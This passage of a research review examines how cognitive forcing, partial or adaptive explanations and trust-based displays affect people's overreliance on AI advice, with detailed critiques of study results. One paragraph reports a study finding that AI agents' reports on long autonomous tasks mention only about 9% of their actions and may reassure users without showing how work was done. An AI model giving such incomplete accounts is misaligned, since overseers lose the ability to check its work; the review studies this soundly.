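Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested four replacements for one of them, and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste.

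The AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few. If it missed the rice, for example, a person could catch the mistake by noticing that rice was not on the list of recognised ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who each tried two displays and judged 12 scored meals with each. The researchers tested the three forcing designs, a version without AI, and two simple displays that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One simple display also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

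| Average | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
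| Found the task difficult (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think before accepting reduced their acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). When the AI was wrong, they also found the right ingredient more than three times as often as they did with simple explanations. With simple explanations, they did slightly worse than if they had picked at random from a list of ten.

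On these meals, people still did much worse with the forcing designs than with no AI, with 27% finding the right ingredient compared with 49%. Forcing also had a weaker effect on the whole answer, which included the replacement. People accepted the AI's complete wrong suggestion 30% of the time with simple explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment cannot show which of the three designs works best. Their results did not differ significantly from each other, and only about 44 people used each one.

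Most other studies of answering first also found that it reduces reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites an experiment by Fogliato and others in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, and one by Green and Chen in which answering first improved how well people and AI performed together. In the skin study, answering first made almost no difference to final accuracy.

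### What forcing costs when the advice is right

Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with forcing as with simple explanations, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve it. Since people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

The averages in the table give a rough idea of how much worse people did with forcing when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so on those meals people must have removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. For the whole answer, the same method gives a gain of six points and a loss of nearly five.

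If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, forcing would help people find the right ingredient only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. For the whole answer, the limit would be about 56%. These estimates are imprecise because the differences in total accuracy were small, but they suggest that forcing does the most good with a mediocre AI, which many organisations would rather replace than build safeguards around. Forcing people to think about a very accurate system's advice is justified only if its rare errors are much more harmful than the extra rejections of good advice.

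Making people think first also takes time on every case. A 30-second wait totals 50 minutes over 100 cases. If the wait worked as well as the three designs did on average, a person would choose about five more right ingredients among the 25 meals with wrong advice and about four fewer among the 75 with right advice. The person would have spent some of those 50 minutes thinking anyway, so the added time is probably shorter.

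Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The earlier invented example of an informative confidence figure shows why this could work. There, the AI was right on 56 of 60 confident cases and 24 of 40 unsure ones. With a gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of five on right advice, the results would be:

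| Where the system forces thought | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice lost | Net change | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 50 minutes |
| The 40 unsure cases | 3.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 | 20 minutes |

Making people think first only when the AI is unsure keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the burden. But people may then learn to trust any advice that comes without an interruption, and four of the 60 confident answers are wrong. Similarly, the students choosing between vehicles accepted more wrong advice when it was labeled "highly confident."

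### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. This is the best-known drawback of cognitive forcing, but the evidence for it is mixed.

On average, people trusted the forcing designs slightly less than the simple ones and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex but no more difficult, and they were keener to use them than to work without AI.

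The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did better with displays that they trusted less, liked less and found more difficult. But catching errors may itself have lowered the ratings, because someone who notices the AI's mistake has a good reason to trust it less, while someone who accepts the mistake may never learn of it. If so, a low rating is partly a sign that the design was working.

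Designers still have to deal with the low ratings, whatever causes them. People may well choose an interface that doesn't make them wait over one that does, and a manager comparing satisfaction scores may do the same.

### Who benefits

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. The researchers were concerned that forcing might mainly help people who already do well, because other demanding interface features have done so.

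| | High need for cognition: simple | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: simple | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
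| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, making people think before accepting it improved their scores on whole answers by nine points if they enjoyed thinking and by three points if they did not. Only the nine-point gain was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that this approach benefits people who enjoy thinking more and could widen the gap between the two groups.

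It seems plausible that forcing helps one group more than the other, but the results don't establish this. Forcing helped the two groups almost equally in removing the right ingredient (21 and 17 points), and both gains were significant. The researchers report separate tests for each group, but a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other does not show that the gains differ, especially with groups this small.

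With both kinds of display, people who enjoy thinking accepted more of the AI's wrong ingredients than others did. One reason is that the others made more mistakes of their own when they didn't follow the AI. With simple explanations, the others chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people who enjoy thinking. So a low rate of overreliance can reflect poor skill at the task.

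People who enjoy thinking gained most from forcing, but their trust in the system and their wish to use it both fell significantly. The ratings of people who enjoy thinking less hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might therefore suit this second group. They did not test this, and people who find thinking tiring may object more when a design forces them to do more of it.

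### Showing only part of the explanation

A partial explanation withholds some of the AI's reasoning so that the person has to work out the rest. For the maze task, it might show only the first half of the path. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that earlier studies found less overreliance with partial explanations and with contrastive explanations, which give the AI's reasons for preferring one option to another. In some cases, people also learned more over the longer term, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

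Partial explanations are risky when the full explanation would have made the error obvious. If the AI's suggested path through a maze crosses a wall in its second half, a person who sees only the first half has to solve the rest of the maze to find the error, and may not bother. In the maze experiments, the display that made the error easiest to see eliminated overreliance, so hiding any of it could only have done harm. Withholding part of an explanation makes more sense when people would skim or trust the whole, as they often do with a fluent paragraph. They should also be able to supply the missing part themselves.

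### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models often produce drafts or plans with many steps, which are less clear-cut to accept or reject. Ghosh and colleagues studied this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, such as an analysis of product reviews or a summary of a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the forcing questions, rated it again and wrote feedback.

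One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed to arrive at it. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". In a separate interview, one participant didn't know how to start checking a draft. They answered the question about assumptions and noticed that the plan relied on information the task had not supplied.

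The assumptions group missed the fewest planted errors, and the what-if group missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", a stronger conclusion than this comparison supports.

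A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high in the assumptions group as in the "Proceed" group (p = 0.002), which would mean that the questions did harm. But the same analysis also implies that people were more accurate on plans with errors, when the raw figures show the reverse, and that more open-minded thinkers were less accurate. All three odd results would disappear if the researchers had accidentally coded inaccurate feedback as accurate. The second analysis would then support their conclusion more strongly than the first does, but only a check of the data could settle whether this happened.

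The forcing questions did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. People rated both exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate.

### Making writers start first

Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay before forming a view may just edit the view in the chatbot's draft. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a chatbot that would not write for people until they had made a start. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 398 people to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using four summaries of evidence.

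In the forcing group, the chatbot began in a teaching mode that could discuss the essay. It unlocked a text-writing mode once a language model judged that the draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Participants in a second group got the text-writing mode after the same delay as someone in the forcing group, even if they had written nothing. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI.

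| Average per person | Ordinary chatbot | Matched delay | Had to start first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of final essay copied from the AI | 47% | 25% | 27% |

People who had to start the essay before getting the chatbot used it more and copied less from it than people with the ordinary chatbot. They also spent longer on the essay and reported more effort. Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages without help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. The group that started first finished this task faster than the other two AI groups, so total time did not differ significantly. It identified errors about as accurately as the group with the matched delay.

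The reduction in copying does not seem to depend on people having started, because the matched delay reduced it just as much. It may not depend on the delay either. Of the 98 people who unlocked the text-writing mode, only 46 ever used it, and about four in five prompts in this group went to the teaching mode. A chatbot that started in teaching mode, with the text-writing mode one click away, might have reduced copying about as much.

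The comparison with the matched delay has other weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited the matched-delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Thirty-four of its 94 members never got the text-writing mode before submitting their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault. Another 16 got it while their page was still empty.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built forcing into every exchange. Twenty-four people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six altered versions:

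| Version | What the user had to do |
|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write a prompt of at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long |
| User Echo | Draft their own answer before the chatbot replied |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys across the keyboard to see the reply |
| Timer Lockout | Slide a control to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time |
| Less is More | Work with one-sentence replies |
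| Elenchus | Work with a chatbot that only asked questions |

All six restrictions increased workload, time spent and people's sense that the writing was their own. Their effects on what people remembered were less consistent. Chen and Gero found that a restriction was useful when it kept people working on the ideas or the wording, and unhelpful when people spent their effort on satisfying it, for example by holding down four keys.

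A gentler approach is to show writers how much they have borrowed from the AI. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, found that people who saw an AI suggestion tended to reuse it. They then built an editor that displays how similar the text is to the AI's suggestions as the person writes. Four students tried it and seemed to become more aware of what they were reusing, but that is too few people to show whether the awareness changed their writing.

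None of these three writing studies recorded whether people accepted wrong advice, so none measured overreliance in the strict sense. Copying from an AI can be reasonable when the text is right.

### Whether people adapt or click through

Forcing designs have so far been tested only in short experiments. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and those by Ghosh and Su and their colleagues took about an hour, so they can't show how people respond after a hundred interruptions. Hospital software is a discouraging precedent, because doctors who must give a reason for overriding an alert often pick a meaningless one.

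A study by Ghosh and colleagues provides some evidence of engagement over an hour. Participants had to examine the assumptions behind only one step of each plan, but on average they examined more than one. However, they were paid and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus.

There is also evidence that people look for ways around restrictions. Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words, and had to reject those that repeated the same sentence because people could otherwise reach the minimum with padding. They also disabled copying in the version with the 15-second timer, so that people couldn't paste the reply elsewhere and read it at leisure. Su and colleagues blocked pasting between their editor and other windows to discourage people from using another chatbot. Welzel and Vincent told participants not to use other language models, but still excluded seven of 54 for using outside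 tools. Office workers can easily open another chatbot, and they don't risk being excluded from a study for doing so.

People can also miss the point of a forcing step. *VArify* (2026) describes a system for checking language model answers about food science. The system shows the evidence before it reveals the answer. One user studied the evidence first, as intended, but another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control that revealed the answer. A language model also writes the system's summary of the evidence, so the summary could mislead a user before the answer appears. The researchers suggest that longer studies examine habituation, in which people stop noticing a repeated step.

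Making people think before they see an AI's answer may also work better when they have enough time. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and others in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could impair it when they were not. Requiring doctors to answer first might therefore help on a quiet ward but do harm in an emergency.

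### Were people just not paying attention?

In a blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes her disappointment on reading that some problem can be solved with cognitive forcing: "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" She argues that if a brief interruption is enough, researchers were probably wrong to assume that people were making deliberate decisions. It is harder to help people who think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs, and an interruption may do nothing for them.

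The meal experiment is open to this objection. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus only for the best performer in each batch. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, and many of the rest may not have been trying very hard either. A dermatologist who looks closely at every photograph might gain much less from a forced pause and would still lose time to it.

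However, inattention is a common cause of real errors, and an easy remedy is worth having. Someone replying to Hullman's post pointed out that people rarely interrupt themselves, so "just stop and think" is harder to follow than it sounds.

Hullman also suggests that forcing would be better used as a baseline, so that more elaborate displays have to beat the improvement from simply making people pay attention. If a new explanation and a plain pause each reduce overreliance by ten points, the explanation may have worked only because it made people stop. The meal experiment did not allow this comparison, because all three forcing designs came with explanations. People may have caught errors by thinking about the meal, without ever using the explanation.

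Forcing may also have reduced overreliance by making the task itself harder, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. This fits their view that people weigh effort against reward. But participants rated the task equally difficult with forcing and with simple explanations, so testing the suggestion would require a measure of effort other than self-reports.

Another objection is that cognitive forcing leaves the advice as narrow as before. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) says that forcing makes people consider options for themselves, but that the system still explains only its own recommendation. In the meal experiment, someone who had correctly picked the rice would have waited 30 seconds and then seen four replacements for a different ingredient, but nothing about rice.

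## Showing less when workload is high: what is saved and what is lost

Cognitive forcing adds work, so it suits people poorly when they have a long queue of cases. Designers could instead give them shorter explanations, or none, but busy people are also among the most likely to accept advice unchecked. Showing less therefore saves effort when checking matters most. How much is lost depends on what the designer removes.

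### Three kinds of content

Some content helps people tell right advice from wrong, such as the path drawn through the maze and the short reasons that showed convoy operators which message to look for. Other content only persuades, so people accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. The rest takes time to read and changes no decisions.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined a kind of content that is mostly just read, the reports AI agents write about long tasks they carry out on their own. The reports mentioned about 9% of the agents' actions, and a reader could recover only about a fifth of what the agents had done. The reports focused more on outcomes, so a user might learn that a job was finished but not how, and a report that reassured the user anyway would be persuasive content.

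The same explanation can be useful to one reader and useless to another. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a change of medicine dose and shows how much each fact counted, such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. An engineer looking for faults in the model might learn something from these numbers, but a nurse has nothing to check them against.

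Designers can sort content by showing an item to a random half of users and comparing the two groups.

| Kind of content | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps tell right from wrong | About the same or more | Less | Longer, or shorter if it saves a search |
| Only persuades | More | More | Usually longer |
| Merely read | The same | The same | Longer |

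If people read an explanation but don't use it, and it doesn't raise their trust, removing it won't harm trust calibration and may even help them check the AI's advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations of an AI's advice on shift plans, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking suggested that people looked at the explanation instead of the plan itself. The researchers attribute these results to the explanation not being prominent or concise enough, so a shorter one might have worked better than none.

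Designers can cut persuasive content when people already trust the system too much, like the medical students who thought the AI was more accurate than it was. When people trust a system too little, cutting this content could make them reject more good advice. The used-car buyers, who overrode the AI too often, might have trusted it too little. For such users, a designer could replace the persuasive content with a single statement of the system's track record, which would take a few seconds once rather than on every case.

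Content that helps people tell right advice from wrong should stay even when workload is high, at least in the cases where it is most useful. Without it, people catch fewer errors and may also come to trust the AI too much. If they never learn the right answers, they can judge the AI only by the errors they notice, so it seems more reliable when they catch fewer of them.

### What six seconds buys

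In an invented example, an AI is wrong on 10 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people catch four of the errors. With explanations that each take six seconds to read, they catch six. Showing an explanation on every case therefore adds 600 seconds of reading and helps people catch two more errors.

Now suppose the AI can also estimate its own certainty, and the 20 cases it is least sure about contain seven of the ten errors. Showing explanations for only those cases takes 120 seconds and catches 7 × 0.20 = 1.4 more errors.

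| Where the explanation appears | Reading time | Errors caught (of 10) | Reading time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 4.0 | |
| All 100 cases | 10 minutes | 6.0 | 5 minutes |
| 20 least certain cases, holding 7 errors | 2 minutes | 5.4 | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 cases, holding 2 errors | 2 minutes | 4.4 | 5 minutes |
| 20 cases, holding 1 error | 2 minutes | 4.2 | 10 minutes |

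The selective display keeps 70% of the benefit with 20% of the reading. Reading the other 80 explanations would take eight minutes and catch 0.6 errors, or about one error every 13 minutes. A person with free time might still read them, but someone with a queue probably has better uses for the time.

Someone who judged the AI only by the errors they caught would estimate its accuracy at 96% without explanations, 94% with all of them and about 95% with the selective display. Its true accuracy is 90%. The selective display calibrates trust only slightly worse than showing everything, and people trust the AI too much even with the full display.

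The example assumes that the explanation helps as much on uncertain cases as on the others. That may overstate the benefit, because highlighted words helped least on the most ambiguous biographies. If the explanation raised detection by only ten points on the uncertain cases, it would catch 0.7 more errors in the two minutes, which is still a better return than showing it everywhere.

### When the certainty estimate is poor

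The last two rows of the table show what happens when the certainty estimate is bad. If the estimate is unrelated to whether the AI is right, the 20 cases selected will contain about two errors, and people will read as much per extra error caught as they would with the full display. Reading time still falls, but only because people see fewer explanations. If the AI tends to be confidently wrong, the 20 cases might contain only one error, which is worse than choosing them at random.

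People may also take a missing explanation as a sign that the case is safe. Suppose this makes them less careful on the 80 cases without explanations, so they catch 30% of the errors there instead of 40%. With the good estimate, those cases contain three errors, so people catch 0.3 fewer, which reduces their gain from 1.4 errors to 1.1. With the uninformative estimate, those cases contain eight errors, so people catch 0.8 fewer. That outweighs their gain of 0.4, and they catch 0.4 fewer errors overall than if they had seen no explanations.

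With the good estimate, people would catch more errors overall under the selective display even if they caught none in the 80 cases, since they would catch 1.2 fewer errors there and 1.4 more in the other 20. With the uninformative estimate, a five-point drop in detection would cancel the benefit. So before hiding explanations, a designer should count how many of the errors in old cases with known answers fall among the least certain fifth of cases. A useful estimate would put far more than a fifth of them there.

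### Shorter text

Shortening every explanation avoids the need to estimate the user's workload. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 people and a simulated smartwatch. A language model used first-person videos of daily activities such as cooking to recommend what the wearer might do next on a device. Each participant tried four displays: no explanation, ordinary text, a short structured explanation, and a structured explanation that appeared automatically only when the model's confidence was low. The structured explanations gave only the wearer's activity, the object in use, the location and the likely goal.

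People acted faster with structured explanations and found them less demanding to read than ordinary text. They were also more likely to accept recommendations when the structured explanation was always visible. But they were less satisfied with it than with ordinary text, because it lacked detail.

The rise in acceptance is a benefit only if the extra recommendations people accepted were good. A label such as "kitchen" might help the wearer notice that the system has misread the scene, but it might equally make a poor suggestion look well founded.

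Cutting text may not save effort, either. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people saw explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for the best settings by choosing which to try next. They reported less mental demand with explanations in any of three formats, and less effort with two of the three. If the explanations came later in the session, this may be partly because people had more practice by then. Even so, a designer who removes an explanation to lower workload should check that users don't have to work out the same thing themselves.

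### Explanations that people have to open

Another option is to show a short reason and put the rest behind a click. People then decide how much to read, but the benefit depends on whether they open the full explanation when the AI is wrong.

Many people skip explanations even when they don't have to click to see them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered once on their own and again after seeing the AI's suggestion, which came with an explanation in most groups. In one of the 15 cases, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

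The researchers first took this as a sign that people weren't trying, then changed their minds. People who took under two seconds over their final answer were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. Longer times probably reflect harder cases, so this difference doesn't mean that reading does harm. But final accuracy was 72%, about the same as the AI's 73%, so people gained little from the text over accepting every suggestion.

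The hidden instruction was also a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. People generally spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. This habit is efficient, but if the person and the AI make the same mistake, the person has little reason to read further and may miss it.

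Reading time depended much more on format than on agreement. Compared with people who had no explanation, people took nearly twice as long with highlighted data, three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with full text, although all three contained the same information. A designer can therefore save readers a lot of time by changing the format, without removing any information.

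When an explanation takes a click to open, some people never open it. Six users of a tutoring system in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) received one to three hints and never looked at the explanations behind them. They said the hints were clear enough, or that they had never wanted explanations. Those reasons make sense for a hint, which a learner can try out, but they are less reassuring for a diagnosis. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a source, even though half of the answers were wrong.

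Wang and colleagues found that people liked controlling when the explanation appeared, but opening it took extra effort. The on-demand version improved trust and satisfaction less than the version that was always visible. People under pressure may be the least willing to make the extra effort.

Meske and colleagues recommend managing the flow of information so that users can follow it, and illustrate their principles with five mock-ups. They based these on theory and on interviews and observations with nursing staff and AI experts, so the mock-ups cannot show which layers people would open. Many people stop at the top layer, so it should hold whatever best helps them spot an error. For the convoy, this would be the name of the hazard, and for a contract, a link to the clause the advice depends on. The model's weights and a longer account of its reasoning can go underneath.

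### Waiting until workload falls

A system could also delay an explanation until the person is less busy, as in the policy that Margondai and Mouloua simulated. In the worked example, a hospital might show explanations for the 20 uncertain cases immediately and leave the other 80 for a quiet hour, so that the eight minutes of reading would not interrupt other work.

Delaying an explanation makes sense only if people can still undo the decision, as a manager can with a staff rota but a doctor can't with an injection. A late explanation may also correct fewer errors than it would have prevented if shown earlier, because it reaches people who have already decided. Margondai and Mouloua note that early information can anchor later reasoning, and people in answer-first experiments tended to keep their own answers.

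It may be better to reduce the workload than to show less. Brand and Schulte (2021) built an assistant for military helicopter crews who also control several unmanned aircraft. It estimates the crew's workload and takes over more of their tasks when the load is high, which could leave them more attention for checking advice.

However, people may find it hard to form a stable idea of how a system behaves if it changes with workload, according to *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, which studied an artificial co-pilot of this kind. When the co-pilot communicated more about itself, people's situation awareness improved. A system that adapts to save people effort may therefore need to explain its adaptation, and following that explanation takes some of the attention the adaptation was meant to save.

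### Showing more when more is at stake

Hospitals already interrupt doctors for severe drug interactions and use quieter warnings for minor ones, and designers could treat explanations the same way. The value of showing an explanation on a case is roughly

value = chance the advice is wrong × gain in detection × harm from the error

In the worked example, each of the 20 uncertain cases has a 35% chance of being wrong, so an explanation catches 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 errors on average. Each of the other 80 cases has a 3.75% chance of being wrong, so an explanation catches only 0.0075. Explaining a confident case is therefore worth the same six seconds only if an error there would do more than nine times as much harm. Missing a melanoma might well be that harmful, so a designer should not choose which cases to explain by certainty alone.

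*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers research on self-steering ships, proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk and to the remote operator's state. The inputs would include traffic, visibility, sensor confidence, how slowly the operator is responding and how often they have intervened.

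High risk calls for more explanation and high workload calls for less, but both can rise together, as when a ship's operator faces dense traffic in fog. Averaging the two would produce a medium amount of text, which may help no one. A more sensible rule is to use risk to determine whether an explanation appears and workload to determine its form. In heavy fog, the operator might see another ship's likely path drawn on the chart, without any text.

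Wang and colleagues based their adaptive display on the model's certainty. They asked the model for a recommendation and its confidence, then asked again five times with more randomness in its answers, and lowered the confidence when the new answers differed from the original. For example, if the model gave 80% confidence at first and 60% on a second try, and the two answers had a similarity of 0.5, the adjusted confidence would be the 70% average multiplied by 0.5, or 35%. This method can detect inconsistent answers, but it is less likely to detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and in that case the display would leave out the explanation.

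Cohen and colleagues calculated what would happen if people didn't see the cases where the AI was confident. They took answers from people who had solved visual puzzles with the AI's probabilities on screen, and replaced a person's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles.

| | Person decides every puzzle | AI decides the confident ones |
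|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| AI's right answers used | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| AI's wrong answers corrected | 37.5% | 31.2% |

Accuracy would have risen by nine points, and people would have had fewer puzzles to solve. But about five of the 30 corrections people had made would have been lost, because the AI was confident about some of its wrong answers. Nobody worked under this rule, so the calculation cannot show whether people would do better or worse on the remaining puzzles with more time.

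### Adapting to how much the person trusts the system

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, chose when to explain by asking people how much they trusted the AI. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering school science questions with two options, and others were doctors choosing among four diagnoses for synthetic patients.

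Doctors' trust in the AI on one problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then adapted the display to people's trust. When trust was 4 or less, a supporting explanation of three or four sentences gave reasons for the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, a counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. At trust levels in between, people saw only the answer and the confidence figure.

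Compared with people who never saw explanations, those who saw supporting explanations when their trust was low rejected correct advice less often, and those who saw counter-explanations when their trust was high accepted wrong advice less often. Inappropriate reliance, measured as the sum of these two error rates, fell by 9% to 38% with supporting explanations and by 19% to 36% with counter-explanations. Final accuracy improved by 8% to 20%.

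The 38% figure is the top of a range, and it covers only cases where people's trust was low and their first answer differed from the AI's. The gains were smaller when all disagreements were counted. The largest gain came with an AI that overstated its confidence, which gave people more reason to distrust it.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, and tested the combined method on 30 people, with 30 others as a comparison group.

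| When the person and the AI disagreed | Same display throughout | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right, trust low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People who saw a supporting explanation on every problem generally improved less than those who saw one only when their trust was low, and among doctors constant explanations lowered accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them. These results suggest that a designer could remove most explanations for busy people and lose nothing, but the researchers tested significance against the group with no explanations, not the group that always had them.

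Comparing only the low-trust moments also has problems. An explanation can change a person's trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different people than those in another. People who rarely trusted the AI also contributed more of these moments.

Some of the benefit may come from the delay rather than the explanations. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and in a separate test, a 10-second pause with no added text reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking did not help. So a pause might replace counter-explanations, but probably not supporting ones, and it would still take up a busy person's time.

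The largest practical obstacle is measuring trust. Few workers would rate their trust after every decision, and many never learn the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of who had been right, using four simple formulas and a trained model. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust, where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. A system that misjudged trust could show someone who already accepts too much advice reasons for accepting it.

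High trust may also be justified, as the researchers acknowledge. A person who is right 67% of the time would do well to trust an AI that is right 95% of the time, and a counter-explanation might only lead them to reject good advice. The experiment did not vary workload, so it cannot show how people respond to a counter-explanation when they are in a hurry.

### Experiments that cut the display under load

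Few experiments seem to reduce what people see when their workload rises and then measure trust calibration. The closest is *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), in which participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission as fast as possible, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Before each building, they chose light armour, which made the search take three seconds, or heavy armour, which made it take seven. Participants who wore light armour and met gunmen lost another 20 seconds.

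The robot had three displays. The simplest showed the robot's report and a recommendation. The middle one added a bar showing how much danger the sensors had detected, and the fullest added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The images were valuable because the recommendation alone was a poor guide. Gunmen were present half the time, so when the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Following that advice cost an average of

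0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

compared with seven for heavy armour. Someone who saw only the recommendation would have done best to wear heavy armour every time. If the images always settled the question, the average search would take five seconds, so they were worth up to two seconds per building, less the time spent looking at them.

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model that inferred trust from whether a person followed the robot, and workload from how long the person took to answer. A controller then chose the display for each building. They tested three versions of the controller, which gave different weights to right decisions and fast answers, on another 197 people.

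People made the best decisions with the fullest display and answered faster with the other two. All three controllers fell in between on both measures. The paper reasonably presents this as a way for designers to choose their own balance between speed and accuracy. But a controller that switched between displays at random would probably have fallen in between too, and the study did not include one.

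A controller could show more information to busier people. In one situation, when a trusting person had just received good advice and the robot recommended heavy armour, the controller that weighted speed and accuracy equally used the simplest display if workload seemed low and added the sensor bar if it seemed high. In the model, people under high workload were more likely to remain under high workload if they saw only the recommendation than if they also saw the bar. Akash and colleagues suggest that too little information left them confused, so they took longer to decide.

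The experiment provides little evidence about trust calibration. People whom the model classed as trusting agreed with the robot 98% of the time, and people it classed as distrustful disagreed more than 99% of the time, so "trust" was nearly the same thing as agreement. Workload was also hard to identify, since a slow answer could come from someone overwhelmed by seven images or from someone examining them carefully. A controller that treated both people as overloaded would remove images that the careful person was using.
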